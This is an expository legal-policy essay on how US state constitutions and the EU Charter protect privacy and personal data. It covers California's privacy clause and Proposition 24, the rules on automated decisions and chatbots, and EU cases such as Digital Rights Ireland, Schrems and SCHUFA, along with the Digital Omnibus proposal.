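The standard example of a reversed constitutional policy is Prohibition in the United States. The states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment in January 1919, and a year later it became illegal to make, transport or sell intoxicating liquor. Smuggling and illegal bars spread, and during the Depression the government wanted the tax revenue. The Twenty-first Amendment ended the ban in December 1933, less than ten months after Congress proposed it. The comparison with technology bans is imperfect. Alcohol had not changed since 1919, so Prohibition shows what happens when a policy loses public support rather than when the technology it covers changes. Millions of people also already drank, and alcohol is far easier to hide than a nuclear reactor. The Mexican vaping ban is a closer match. Congress still had some room to adjust Prohibition through ordinary legislation. The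 amendment did not define "intoxicating", and in March 1933, months before repeal, Congress legalised weak beer by statute.

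## Privacy and data rights in US state constitutions

The US Constitution does not mention privacy, but about a dozen state constitutions expressly protect it, and a few explicitly cover electronic data. Most of these clauses are a sentence or less, so courts and legislatures have had to supply the detail. California has also tried an intermediate form of entrenchment, a statute that the legislature may strengthen but not weaken.

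### California's 1972 amendment

In November 1972, California voters approved Proposition 11 by about 63% to 37%. The measure, which the legislature had put on the ballot, added "privacy" to the inalienable rights in the first section of the state constitution but did not define the word.

Courts have therefore relied on the official voter pamphlet to work out what voters meant. In it, the measure's supporters warned of "government snooping and data collecting", a passage quoted in a separate opinion in the California Supreme Court's *Hill v. National Collegiate Athletic Assn*. They said computerised records made it possible to build "cradle-to-grave" profiles of every American, and that nothing effectively restrained government or business from doing so.

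The clause's first big test came in *White v. Davis* (1975). Los Angeles police officers had posed as university students and filed reports on what people said in class. The California Supreme Court treated the clause as self-executing and drew four concerns from the pamphlet: secret government surveillance, the collection of unnecessary data by government and business, the use of data for a new purpose, and the lack of checks on whether records are accurate. Courts still use this list, which reappears in *California Privacy Protection Agency v. Superior Court of Sacramento County*, a 2024 California Court of Appeal decision about the state's newer privacy statutes.

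These concerns apply easily to AI. A company that trains facial recognition software on photos people posted for their friends is using data for a new purpose. If a hiring program rejects someone because of an error in an old record, the problem is accuracy.

### The *Hill* test

The California Supreme Court did not settle whether the clause binds private organisations until *Hill* in 1994. Stanford University athletes had challenged drug tests by the National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), a private body that runs college sport, in which monitors watched them urinate. The court held that the clause does bind private organisations, largely because the pamphlet had mentioned business as well as government.

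The court also set a test. A person who sues must show:

1. a legally protected privacy interest;
2. a reasonable expectation of privacy in the circumstances;
3. a serious invasion of that interest.

Even then, the organisation can win if its conduct served interests that outweigh the invasion of privacy. The person can reply that the organisation could have used less intrusive means.

The athletes lost because they could expect less privacy than other students, since they knew about the tests in advance and were used to medical examinations, and because the NCAA had good reasons to want fair competition and healthy players. A lower court had ruled for them by requiring the NCAA to show a compelling interest, a much harder standard to meet. The state Supreme Court kept that standard only for some cases, such as those about fundamental personal autonomy.

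Critics think the court removed much of the protection voters had approved. SCOCAblog's *California’s constitutional privacy guarantee needs a reset* argues that the pamphlet set a high standard for justifying an invasion of privacy, which the court replaced with a low one. Ozer's (2025) history of the amendment calls the right "largely latent for the past thirty years".

Many claims fail because the invasion isn't serious enough. *Hill* requires an "egregious breach of the social norms" behind the right. In *Folgelstrom v. Lamps Plus* (2011), a shop asked customers for their postcodes, used the postcodes to find their home addresses and mailed them advertisements. An appeal court called this "routine commercial behavior" and rejected the claim.

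The requirement of a reasonable expectation of privacy is also a problem, because what people can reasonably expect depends on social norms and on what they have agreed to. Most people accept privacy policies without reading them. As tracking becomes normal, people have less reason to expect privacy, so the clause may come to protect less even though its wording stays the same.

Other claims fail when courts weigh privacy against the state's interests. While investigating a complaint about a doctor, California's medical board searched a prescription database for records of the doctor's patients without a warrant. In *Lewis v. Superior Court* (2017), the California Supreme Court decided that the state's interest in protecting patients from bad doctors and drug abuse justified the search.

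### Tracking, scraping and AI

Plaintiffs do better when a company has acted against its own assurances. In 2020 a federal appeals court let a constitutional claim against Facebook go ahead because the company had tracked people's browsing after they logged out while suggesting that it wouldn't. Facebook settled for $90 million. In September 2025 a federal jury ordered Google to pay about $425 million, little more than $4 a person, to some 98 million people who had switched off a tracking setting. Google had gone on collecting data about what they did in apps. The jury found for them on the constitutional claim and a related common-law claim.

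Clearview AI built a facial recognition service from billions of photos copied from websites. In 2022, claims under the privacy clause of California's constitution survived Clearview's early attempts to have them dismissed. A national class action against the company ended in a settlement that a judge approved in 2025, so that case produced no final ruling on whether scraping photos for AI violates the clause.

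Lawyers often prefer California's 1967 wiretap statute to the state constitution's privacy clause. The statute allows damages of $5,000 per violation, and plaintiffs don't have to prove that the invasion was egregious. In *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), a federal judge let callers use it to sue Google over AI software that listened to their customer-service calls. So far, the statute has probably been at least as useful against AI as the constitutional clause.

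### Proposition 24 and its one-way amendment rule

The 1972 privacy clause in California's constitution did not spell out how people could learn what data a company held about them or stop the company from selling it. The legislature created those rights in the California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018. It acted under pressure from Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer who had collected enough signatures for a privacy initiative and agreed to withdraw it if the act passed. Industry groups then lobbied to narrow the act before it took effect.

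Mactaggart returned with Proposition 24, an initiative statute that expanded the act, created an agency to enforce it and restricted later amendments. Voters approved the measure in November 2020 by 56% to 44%. The text published by the campaign behind it, Californians for Consumer Privacy, includes findings that link the measure to the 1972 amendment and describe control over the use and sale of personal data as fundamental to the right of privacy.

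California's legislature needs voters' approval to change an initiative statute, unless the initiative itself says otherwise. Proposition 24 lets the legislature amend it by a simple majority if the change is "consistent with and further[s] the purpose and intent" of the act, according to the California Globe, a news site. The act's stated purposes include letting people control how businesses use their data, and allowing amendments that improve the law's operation only if they "do not compromise or weaken consumer privacy". The legislature therefore still needs voters' approval to weaken the act's privacy protections.

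People can exercise their right to opt out of the sale of personal data by having their browser send every website a signal not to sell or share it. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Text of Regulations* (2026), a business that sells data must treat this signal as a valid opt-out request and may not demand more information than is necessary to send the signal.

Suppose a later legislature passes a bill that lets businesses ignore the opt-out signal and make each visitor fill in a form instead. Someone who uses 200 websites would have to complete 200 forms rather than change one setting. The bill would plainly give people less control, though advertisers might say that forms prevent accidental opt-outs. A court would probably refuse to apply the bill, even if both houses had passed it unanimously. The legislature could still put the change on the ballot, where a simple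 majority of voters could approve it.

A bill that strengthens privacy protections needs no such vote. The California Legislature's *SB 1223* added neural data (measurements of activity in a person's nervous system) to the sensitive information that the act protects. Then, in 2025, the legislature required browsers to offer the signal. Another bill followed in September 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026).

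Courts enforce limits of this kind. Proposition 103, a 1988 initiative on insurance rates, also allowed only amendments that furthered its purposes. The legislature later exempted surety insurers, which guarantee that someone else will meet an obligation. In *Amwest v. Wilson* (1995), the California Supreme Court struck down the exemption. The court would have upheld it if any reasonable reading of the change furthered the initiative's purposes, but it found none.

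The one-way rule works less well when a change strengthens privacy in one respect and weakens it in another. If AI agents start doing most people's browsing, the legislature may want to replace the browser signal with something different, and a company that disliked the replacement could argue in court that it protects people less. The rule also makes it harder to correct protections that were too strict to begin with. If deletion rights turned out to damage medical research, legislators would need voters' approval to loosen them.

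### The automated decision rules

Proposition 24 required the new agency to write rules on access and opt-out rights for "automated decisionmaking technology", but left the term undefined. It did not itself give people a right to refuse automated decisions, so for AI it worked much like an enabling clause. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, calls the rulemaking provision "essentially a placeholder".

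The agency formally proposed broad rules in November 2024. According to 4As, an advertising trade body, the rules would have covered software that makes a decision, replaces a human decision or "substantially facilitate[s]" one. They would also have covered profiling for advertising and restricted the use of personal data to train AI.

Mactaggart, by then a member of the agency's board, voted against advancing the proposal. According to Mondaq, he thought that the definition was too broad and that the required risk assessments would overwhelm the agency with paperwork. The National Law Review's *California Regulator Releases Updated Draft Regulations, Scales Back Proposed AI Privacy Rules* (2025) reported that industry groups, state lawmakers and Governor Gavin Newsom also opposed the original version.

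In May 2025 the agency cut the proposal back. The new draft removed every reference to behavioural advertising and artificial intelligence, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that board members dropped the references to artificial intelligence to leave the legislature room to write a general AI law.

| Subject | Proposal of November 2024 | Final rules |
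| --- | --- | --- |
| Software that helps a human decide | Covered if it substantially facilitates the decision | Not covered if the human is properly involved |
| Profiling for behavioural advertising | Covered | Removed |
| Insurance, criminal justice, essential goods | Covered as significant decisions | Removed |

The final rules apply to decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Human involvement puts software outside the rules only if the person knows how to interpret its output, reviews that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. For example, when a bank's software recommends refusing a loan, the rules apply if the loan officer accepts every recommendation without looking, but not if the officer studies the application and sometimes overrules the software. The 2024 proposal could have covered both cases.

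Before using covered software, a business must tell people how it works and what their rights are. It must then either let them opt out or let them appeal to a human who can overturn the result. Zweifel-Keegan notes an exception for software that only assesses whether someone can do a job or a course, if it works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. Many job applicants will therefore have no right to opt out.

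Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* criticised the narrower list of decisions. It also objected that companies will not have to publish their risk assessments and need to show them to regulators only on request.

State lawyers approved the rules on 23 September 2025. They took effect in January 2026, but businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the duties on automated decisions, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). That deadline is more than six years after the vote.

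The amendment limit did not prevent any of these cuts, because it restricts the legislature and Proposition 24 had left the content of the rules to the agency. The agency can also change the rules again through ordinary rulemaking. According to the IAPP, Mactaggart reminded the board before the final vote that "nothing is written in stone". The most AI-specific part of Proposition 24 is therefore among its least entrenched.

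### The 2026 initiatives on children and chatbots

In October 2025 Newsom signed a law on companion chatbots, AI systems designed for continuing social conversation. It required reminders to children that they were talking to a machine, and measures against suicidal content. He vetoed a stricter bill sponsored by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, which then filed an initiative. In December OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, filed a rival initiative that largely matched the new law.

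The Common Sense and OpenAI initiatives were both statutes. The legislature could have amended the Common Sense version by a simple majority but would have needed two-thirds to amend OpenAI's, according to Ballotpedia's *Five ballot initiatives filed in California to regulate artificial intelligence*. If both had passed, the one with more votes would have cancelled the other.

The two sponsors merged their proposals in January 2026. The joint measure, the *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act* (2026), required AI companies to estimate users' ages, assess risks to children, offer parental controls and pay for annual audits. It kept OpenAI's two-thirds rule and allowed only amendments that furthered its purposes. People could still sue under the 2025 law, but only the state attorney general could enforce the new duties.

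The measure would have amended California's Business and Professions Code, and the Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-036* (2026) called it a "statutory initiative". CalMatters (2026) reported instead that it would amend the state constitution, and State Senator Steve Padilla, who had written the 2025 law, objected that a constitutional amendment would be unnecessarily hard to revise. His concern also applied to the statutory measure, because the two-thirds rule would have bound the legislature.

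John Bennett of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, an advocacy group, made a similar objection in LAist's *OpenAI-backed ballot measure draws scrutiny from child safety advocates*. He feared legislators would be unable to respond within a year or two if chatbots caused new kinds of harm. His group also criticised the definition of "severe harm", which covered physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence but not emotional distress.

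The state cleared the measure for signature gathering on 10 February, according to Ballotpedia's *California AI Companion Chatbot Regulations Initiative (2026)*. Two days later, the children's advocacy group Fairplay (2026) and the AI policy group Encode welcomed OpenAI's decision to drop it. Common Sense also halted its effort, and the subject went back to the legislature.

Padilla's new bill, SB 1119, built on the initiative's framework. The July version was stricter than the initiative in several ways (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). It covered severe psychological harm, let injured children and their parents sue, and by default limited a child to two hours a day with a chatbot. Its maximum penalty for an intentional violation was $15,000 per child, compared with $10,000 per wilful violation in the initiative. OpenAI (2026) wrote to Newsom in August to support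 the final bill, and he signed it on 10 September (Lecher, 2026).

The new law thus came eight months after the sponsors filed the joint measure and nearly two months before voters could have approved it. The legislature can amend the law by a simple majority, but the initiative may have sped up its passage. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) quoted Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense, as hoping that legislators would pass something similar. The threat of a vote had also helped Mactaggart get a law through the legislature in 2018.

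If voters had approved the initiative, the two-thirds rule alone might not have stopped the legislature from strengthening it, since the state senate passed an earlier version of SB 1119 by 39 votes to 0. The requirement that amendments further the measure's purposes could have been a bigger obstacle. One stated purpose was enforcement by the attorney general, so a company could have argued that letting families sue over the new duties was inconsistent with that purpose. A one-way rule protects the purposes its drafters wrote into the measure, and one drafter of this initiative was a company it would have regulated.

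### Electronic data in Missouri, New Hampshire and Michigan

Three other states added data protection to their constitutions between 2014 and 2020. Their legislatures proposed the amendments, and voters approved them by large margins.

| State | Vote in favour | What the clause protects | What the legislature needs to amend it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missouri, 2014 | 75% | "electronic communications and data", from unreasonable searches | A majority of each house, then of voters |
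| New Hampshire, 2018 | 81% | A right to live free from government intrusion in "private or personal information" | 60% of each chamber, then two-thirds of voters |
| Michigan, 2020 | 89% | Electronic data and electronic communications, from unreasonable searches | Two-thirds of each house, then a majority of voters |

NHPR's *N.H. Voters OK Two Constitutional Amendments* reported on election night that the New Hampshire clause had easily won the two-thirds vote the state requires. Popular clauses of this kind can pass under even the hardest state amendment procedures.

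None of the three provisions applies to companies. New Hampshire's text refers to the government, and the other two are part of clauses on searches and warrants.

Missouri and Michigan mostly wrote down protections that people already had under federal court rulings. In June 2014, six weeks before Missouri voted, the US Supreme Court held unanimously in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they arrest. The federal appeals court that covers Michigan had required warrants for email in 2010, and the Supreme Court's *Carpenter* ruling on phone location records came two years before Michigan's vote.

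Few if any reported decisions depend on the new wording about data. Missouri courts generally read the state's search clause to give the same protection as the Fourth Amendment, and adding data to the list of protected things does not by itself change what counts as a reasonable search. In *People v. Carson* (2025), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that a warrant allowing police to search everything on a suspect's phone was too broad. The court relied on the Fourth Amendment, and the case was a poor test of Michigan's new clause because the investigation had begun before the clause took effect.

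The amendments could matter more if the US Supreme Court narrowed rulings such as *Riley*, because Missouri would still have a constitutional clause that mentions data. They could also matter for data that companies hold, where federal protection has gaps. But Missouri and Michigan did not specify whether a customer's records at an internet company count as the customer's own data, so a court could still apply the third-party doctrine.

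New Hampshire's wording is broader because it isn't limited to searches and doesn't contain the word "unreasonable". Someone could use it to challenge, for example, a state agency that feeds tax records into software for predicting fraud. A court would then have to decide which intrusions the state can justify, because the clause cannot sensibly forbid the tax office from looking at tax returns.

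State courts can also protect data more strongly than federal law does, even when the state constitution doesn't mention data. In *State v. Reid* (2008), New Jersey's highest court held that people can expect privacy in the subscriber information they give to an internet provider, although federal courts had held the opposite. New Jersey's search clause closely resembles the Fourth Amendment, so the difference came from how the judges interpreted the clause, not from its wording.

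### Montana's privacy right and its data statutes

Montana adopted a new constitution in 1972, the year California added its privacy clause. Montana's constitution provides that privacy "shall not be infringed without the showing of a compelling state interest". This is stricter than the *Hill* test because the state must always show a compelling interest. However, the Montana Supreme Court held in *State v. Long* (1985) that the clause restricts only the state.

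Montana's constitutional privacy clause has changed the outcome of cases. In *State v. Goetz* (2008), informants wearing hidden recording equipment bought drugs while police listened without a warrant. The Fourth Amendment allows this, since anyone you talk to may repeat what you say. The Montana court held that the state constitution prohibits it, relying on both the privacy clause and the search clause.

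The legislature has nevertheless written most of Montana's rules on new technology. In 2013 it became the first in the country to require police to get a warrant for phone location data, five years before *Carpenter*. A 2023 statute bars state and local government from using facial recognition for continuous surveillance and generally requires police to get a warrant before using it to identify a suspect. These rules include details that the constitutional sentence does not, such as which crimes justify a search and what officials must record.

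Montana voters added "electronic data and communications" to the state constitution's search clause in 2022, with 82% in favour. Police could still avoid the warrant requirement by buying data that brokers collect from apps and sell to anyone. In 2025 the legislature closed much of that gap by statute, which was easier than waiting for a court to decide whether a purchase counts as a search.

Because the privacy clause does not bind companies, Montana also needed a statute to cover them. Its Consumer Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2024 and lets people opt out of profiling used for solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. The legislature normally meets every other year, but it amended the act at its next session, in 2025. Among other changes, it lowered the number of customers a company must have before the act applies from 50,000 to 25,000.

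## Data protection in the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights

Like Montana, the European Union regulates companies' use of data mainly through ordinary legislation, above all the GDPR, which also covers most public bodies. The EU also has a bill of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights, and its Court of Justice can annul EU laws that breach the Charter. The Court has used the Charter's privacy and data protection rights to annul one directive, as well as two decisions on sending data to the United States.

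### Articles 7 and 8

Article 7 of the *Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2016) protects private and family life, the home and communications, and Article 8 protects personal data. Anyone who processes such data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with the person's consent or "some other legitimate basis laid down by law" (EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, *Article 8*). People can see the data collected about them and have it corrected. An independent authority must check that organisations comply.

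Articles 7 and 8 overlap, but Article 8, like the data protection right that Spain's Constitutional Court recognised, also covers information that isn't private. If a tax office copies a plumber's name and customer reviews from her public website, Article 7 may not help her because the information is already public. Article 8 still applies, so the office needs a legal basis and she can ask what data it holds about her.

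Article 8 is technology-neutral, since it doesn't mention computers. It is also unusually detailed for a bill of rights, because its drafters based it partly on the EU's 1995 data protection directive and so entrenched the main elements of an ordinary law.

The EU institutions proclaimed the Charter in December 2000 as a political declaration. It became binding on 1 December 2009, when the Lisbon Treaty gave it the same legal value as the EU treaties. Adding or removing a right would therefore require a treaty revision ratified by all 27 member states, which have never revised the treaties for this purpose. The GDPR is much easier to amend. A Commission proposal needs a majority in the European Parliament and the votes of 15 governments representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

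The Charter binds the EU's institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. Companies must obey the GDPR, which the Court of Justice interprets in light of the Charter, so Article 8 has some effect between private parties. In *Google Spain* (2014), the Court relied on Articles 7 and 8 in interpreting the 1995 Data Protection Directive to let people have some links removed from the results of searches for their name.

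### The Article 52 test and *Digital Rights Ireland*

Neither right is absolute. Under Article 52, a law may limit a Charter right if the limit passes four tests:

1. It has a basis in law.
2. It respects the essence of the right.
3. It genuinely serves a public interest that the EU recognises, or protects other people's rights.
4. It is proportionate, meaning that it is suitable for its aim and goes no further than necessary.

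According to the official explanation in FRA's *Scope and interpretation of rights and principles*, the Charter's protection "may never be lower" than that of the European Convention on Human Rights.

The best-known application of the test is *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union. After the 2004 Madrid and 2005 London bombings, the EU adopted a directive that made phone and internet companies keep records of everyone's communications for six months to two years. The records showed who had contacted whom, when and from where, but not what they said. An Irish campaign group and more than 11,000 people in Austria challenged the national laws that implemented the directive, and courts in both countries asked the Court of Justice whether the directive itself was valid.

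The Court first held that the directive limited both rights. Its press release, *The Court of Justice declares the Data Retention Directive to be invalid* (2014), called the interference "wide-ranging and particularly serious". People whose records are kept without their knowledge may feel constantly watched.

Nobody seriously disputed that the limit had a basis in law. The directive also respected the essence of both rights, because companies did not record the content of messages and had to follow some data security rules. It served a recognised public interest, the fight against serious crime. The records were suitable for that purpose, even though criminals could avoid leaving them by communicating anonymously.

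The directive failed on necessity. The Court identified four main problems:

- **Coverage.** Companies had to keep records on practically everyone in Europe, including people with no link to crime and people with a duty of professional secrecy, such as lawyers.
- **Access.** Each state could define the serious crimes for which police could use the records, and no court or independent body had to approve a request.
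- **Duration.** The minimum of six months applied to every type of record, however useful it was.
- **Security.** Companies could take cost into account when choosing safeguards and could store the records outside the EU, where an independent authority might be unable to check them.

The Court therefore held that the legislature had "exceeded the limits imposed by compliance with the principle of proportionality" (IPPT, *Data Retention Directive invalid because it exceeds the limits of proportionality*, 2014). It annulled the whole directive with effect from 2006, but by the time it ruled, companies had been keeping the records for years.

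Article 8 has only three short paragraphs, and none covers how long a phone company may keep its records. The judges derived these requirements from the idea of necessity. In *Fundamental Rights, General Principles of EU Law, and the Charter*, Tridimas counts the right to personal data among three principles that have provided "fruitful grounds for judicial activism".

### Compliance with the data retention rulings

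The 2014 judgment annulled the directive but not the national laws that implemented it. It also left unclear whether a state with strict rules on access could go on keeping everyone's records. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016), the Court decided that states could not do this, at least for fighting crime.

Many states were slow to comply. Privacy International, a campaign group, surveyed data retention laws in 21 member states in 2017 and found widespread failure to meet the Court's standards. That year Denmark's justice minister conceded that the Danish law was incompatible with the ruling, but Denmark did not replace it until 2022. Portugal's law also remained in force until 2022.

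Other national courts resisted. In 2021 France's highest administrative court let investigators of serious crime use records that companies kept for national security. The Court of Justice ruled out that practice the following year in a case brought by Graham Dwyer. An Irish jury had convicted him of murder partly on phone records. The Court found Ireland's retention law incompatible with EU law, but Irish judges upheld his conviction.

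The Court has also relaxed its rule. In 2020 it allowed states to order general retention for a limited time if they face a serious, genuine threat to national security. France and Denmark have used this exception by declaring such a threat and renewing the declaration every year. In 2024 the Court made it easier for states to keep and use internet addresses to investigate ordinary crimes, such as copyright infringement.

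The Charter thus constrained the EU legislature much more than it constrained the states. The legislature did not replace the directive in the decade after the ruling. National police forces wanted the records, and the Court of Justice could not act until a national court referred a case or the Commission sued. This partly answers Levinson's question about what holds a government to its constitution.

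### The *Schrems* cases

Personal data can move freely from the EU to another country if the Commission decides that the country protects it adequately. Because US law gives companies and intelligence agencies more freedom, the Commission has approved a series of frameworks that American companies can join.

| Framework | Approved | Result in court |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Harbour | 2000 | Annulled in 2015 (*Schrems I*) |
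| Privacy Shield | 2016 | Annulled in 2020 (*Schrems II*) |
| Data Privacy Framework | 2023 | Upheld by the General Court in 2025, then appealed |

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how much data the agency obtained from American internet companies. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, asked the Irish data protection authority to stop Facebook from sending his data to the United States. The authority refused to investigate because the Commission had approved Safe Harbour.

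The Court of Justice annulled that approval in October 2015. It held that another country's protection must be "essentially equivalent" to the EU's. A law that gives authorities general access to the content of communications violates the essence of Article 7, so no public interest can justify it. The data retention directive had not violated that essence because it excluded content. The Court also held that a national authority must be able to investigate a complaint even when the Commission has approved the transfers, partly because Article 8 requires independent supervision.

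The Commission approved Privacy Shield nine months later. The Court annulled it in July 2020 because US surveillance programmes were still not limited to what was strictly necessary. Europeans could complain to an ombudsperson in the US State Department, but the Court doubted the office's independence and found it could not bind the intelligence agencies. Companies could still transfer data under standard contracts if these gave enough protection in practice. In 2023 the Irish authority fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for transfers that did not meet this standard.

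For the third framework, President Joe Biden ordered intelligence agencies in 2022 to collect only what was necessary and proportionate. His executive order also led to a Data Protection Review Court, whose rulings bind the agencies. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, sued to annul the Commission's approval of the framework, arguing that this court was not independent. The EU's General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, dismissed the case in September 2025. It found that the US attorney general could remove the review court's judges only for cause, and that American agencies did not need prior approval for bulk collection if judges could review it afterwards. Latombe appealed in October 2025.

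The General Court assessed US law as it stood when the Commission approved the framework in July 2023, so it did not consider President Donald Trump's removal, in January 2025, of three members of the board that oversees the agencies' privacy safeguards. An entrenched European right helped change American surveillance rules, but those rules are easier to reverse than a statute because any president could revoke the executive order without asking Congress.

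### Automated decisions and credit scores

The Charter doesn't mention automated decisions, but Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if it needs to do so for a contract with the person, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards allows it. In the first two cases, the person can demand that a human review the decision.

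In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court of Justice considered the case of someone whom a lender had refused a loan after Germany's main credit agency, SCHUFA, gave them a poor score. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described in general terms how it was calculated, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It argued that Article 22 of the GDPR did not apply to it because the lender had made the decision.

The Court disagreed, holding that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the applicant might not be able to find out how the score was calculated, because SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain it and the lender, which would have to explain the decision, wouldn't know. The Court also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a company must comply even if nobody complains. By the same reasoning, a recruitment company whose AI scores job applicants could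 be making automated decisions if an employer rejects whoever gets a low score.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The GDPR entitles people in this situation to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that the credit agency must explain which data it used and how, in terms the customer can understand. A complex formula is not enough. It might be acceptable to tell her how different data would have changed the result, for instance that she would have passed with one fewer unpaid bill.

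The agency also said its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company must show the disputed information to a judge or data protection authority, who then decides how much the customer may see. Austria could not exclude trade secrets from disclosure altogether.

These judgments settle part of the question that Ahmad and Islam's draft clause on "meaningful explanations" left open. But the Court was interpreting a statute, which the legislature can change. The right to see one's own data is in Article 8 of the Charter itself, so the legislature would find it harder to remove than the ban in Article 22 of the GDPR.

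### The Digital Omnibus and the definition of personal data

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and several other digital laws that aimed to reduce the cost of compliance. A companion proposal covered the AI Act, and the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that members approved those changes in June 2026. The GDPR proposals have moved much more slowly.

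The proposal had four parts that matter most for AI:

- **Personal data.** Information would not count as personal data for an organisation that has no realistic means of identifying the person, even if another organisation could identify them.
- **Coded data.** The Commission could set criteria for when pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names, stops being personal data for some organisations.
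- **AI training.** A new Article 88c would confirm that companies may rely on their "legitimate interest" to use personal data for developing and running AI. This existing legal basis requires no consent, but it fails if the person's interests outweigh the company's.
- **Automated decisions.** A company could fully automate a decision that it needed for a contract even if a human could have made the decision instead.

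Suppose a hospital replaces its patients' names with codes, keeps the key and sends the records to an AI developer. If the developer couldn't identify anyone, the records would not be personal data for the developer. It could train a model on them without needing a legal basis under the GDPR, and patients would have no GDPR right to get access from it or have it delete the records. The hospital would still have to obey the GDPR.

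The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the proposal on 10 February 2026. The opinion, *Digital Omnibus* (2026), "strongly urge[s]" legislators to reject the new definition because it would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

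The main Charter argument that the EDPB and EDPS made against the Digital Omnibus proposal concerned the definition of personal data. Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2026) reports that they placed the definition at the core of Article 8 and argued that narrowing it would harm the fundamental right. They also objected to letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stops being personal, since that determines where data protection law applies. They wanted Article 22 of the GDPR to remain a clear prohibition, as the Court of Justice had interpreted it, and regretted that the Commission had not carried out a full impact assessment.

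They were milder on AI training. They had already accepted in 2024 that legitimate interest could sometimes justify it, so they thought a special article was unnecessary. They supported an exemption for sensitive data that ends up in training sets by accident, but wanted safeguards throughout an AI system's life. They also welcomed several other changes, including a longer deadline for reporting data breaches.

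Defenders of the new definition replied that it only wrote the Court's case law into the statute. The Commission's introductory text, reproduced in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes the amendments as "preserving the same level of data protection". IAPP's *EU Digital Omnibus* argues that none of the wording is new. Privacy World's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data under the GDPR* (2026), a law firm's blog post, relies on the Court's September 2025 decision in *EDPS v SRB*. In that case, an EU agency had collected comments from a failed bank's shareholders and creditors and sent coded versions to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that coded data is not always personal data for everyone who receives it, but that the agency, which could identify the commenters, had to tell them who might receive their comments.

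That judgment supports much of the Commission's text, but one sentence is harder to defend. It provided that information does not become personal for an organisation merely because someone who might receive it later could identify the person. Carmakers share vehicle identification numbers with repairers and parts dealers. In 2023 the Court held that if these recipients can link a number to its owner, the number is personal data for them and "indirectly" for the carmaker too. Abreu Advogados (2026), a law firm, cites this case in its summary of the authorities' objections. It also reports their concern that defining what is not personal data would encourage companies to look for gaps.

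Article 8 does not define "personal data". If the Charter adopted the GDPR's definition, the legislature could narrow an entrenched right by amending an ordinary law. The Court could instead hold that the term has its own meaning in the Charter, and annul any GDPR amendment that excluded too much. Drafters of AI clauses face the same problem with terms such as "automated decision", since a narrow statutory definition can leave a broad right with little effect.

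### Where the proposal stands

The member states dropped the new definition of personal data from their working text in February 2026, which Digital Watch's *EU drops revised GDPR personal data definition amid regulatory pressure* attributes to resistance from regulators and civil society. The Council, which represents the governments, agreed its full negotiating position on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). That position keeps the current definition and adds wording on coded data, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

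The governments did keep an article on AI, now numbered 88bis. White says their changes clarify the legal basis and the need for safeguards. *AI* (2026), by noyb, the campaign group that Schrems founded, calls the result a "digital expropriation". noyb reads the article as letting companies assume that their interest in AI outweighs people's rights, even for decades-old chats and for people who have never used an AI product. It adds that the article's safeguards already apply to all processing. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, had objected to the Commission's version too.

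This article would be harder to challenge under the Charter than the definition would. Article 8 lets the legislature choose a legal basis other than consent, and training a model to translate text is very different from keeping police records on a whole population. But in *Digital Rights Ireland* the Court objected to a law that covered practically everyone without distinction. If noyb is right about how the article would work, judges could similarly question whether it is necessary. The article would be much easier to defend if it still required a real balancing of interests in each case.

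Parliament has yet to agree its position, so the final negotiations cannot begin. Its members tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and the rules on online tracking, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026). In early December 2026, *Digital Omnibus*, by the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv, reported that talks in Parliament had paused because the largest group, the centre-right EPP, was divided. *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (Stan, 2026) reports that industry groups find the reform too slow and digital rights groups think it goes too far. A year after the proposal, a coalition that included France's Human Rights League urged legislators not to sacrifice rights for simplification (LDH, *Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

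The Charter has so far influenced the proposal without a lawsuit. The authorities could describe the definition as part of a fundamental right, and a legislature that ignored them would have risked another annulment. It is hard to tell how much this mattered, because governments may also have disliked the uncertainty a new definition would create for businesses.

### Proposals for AI rights in the Charter

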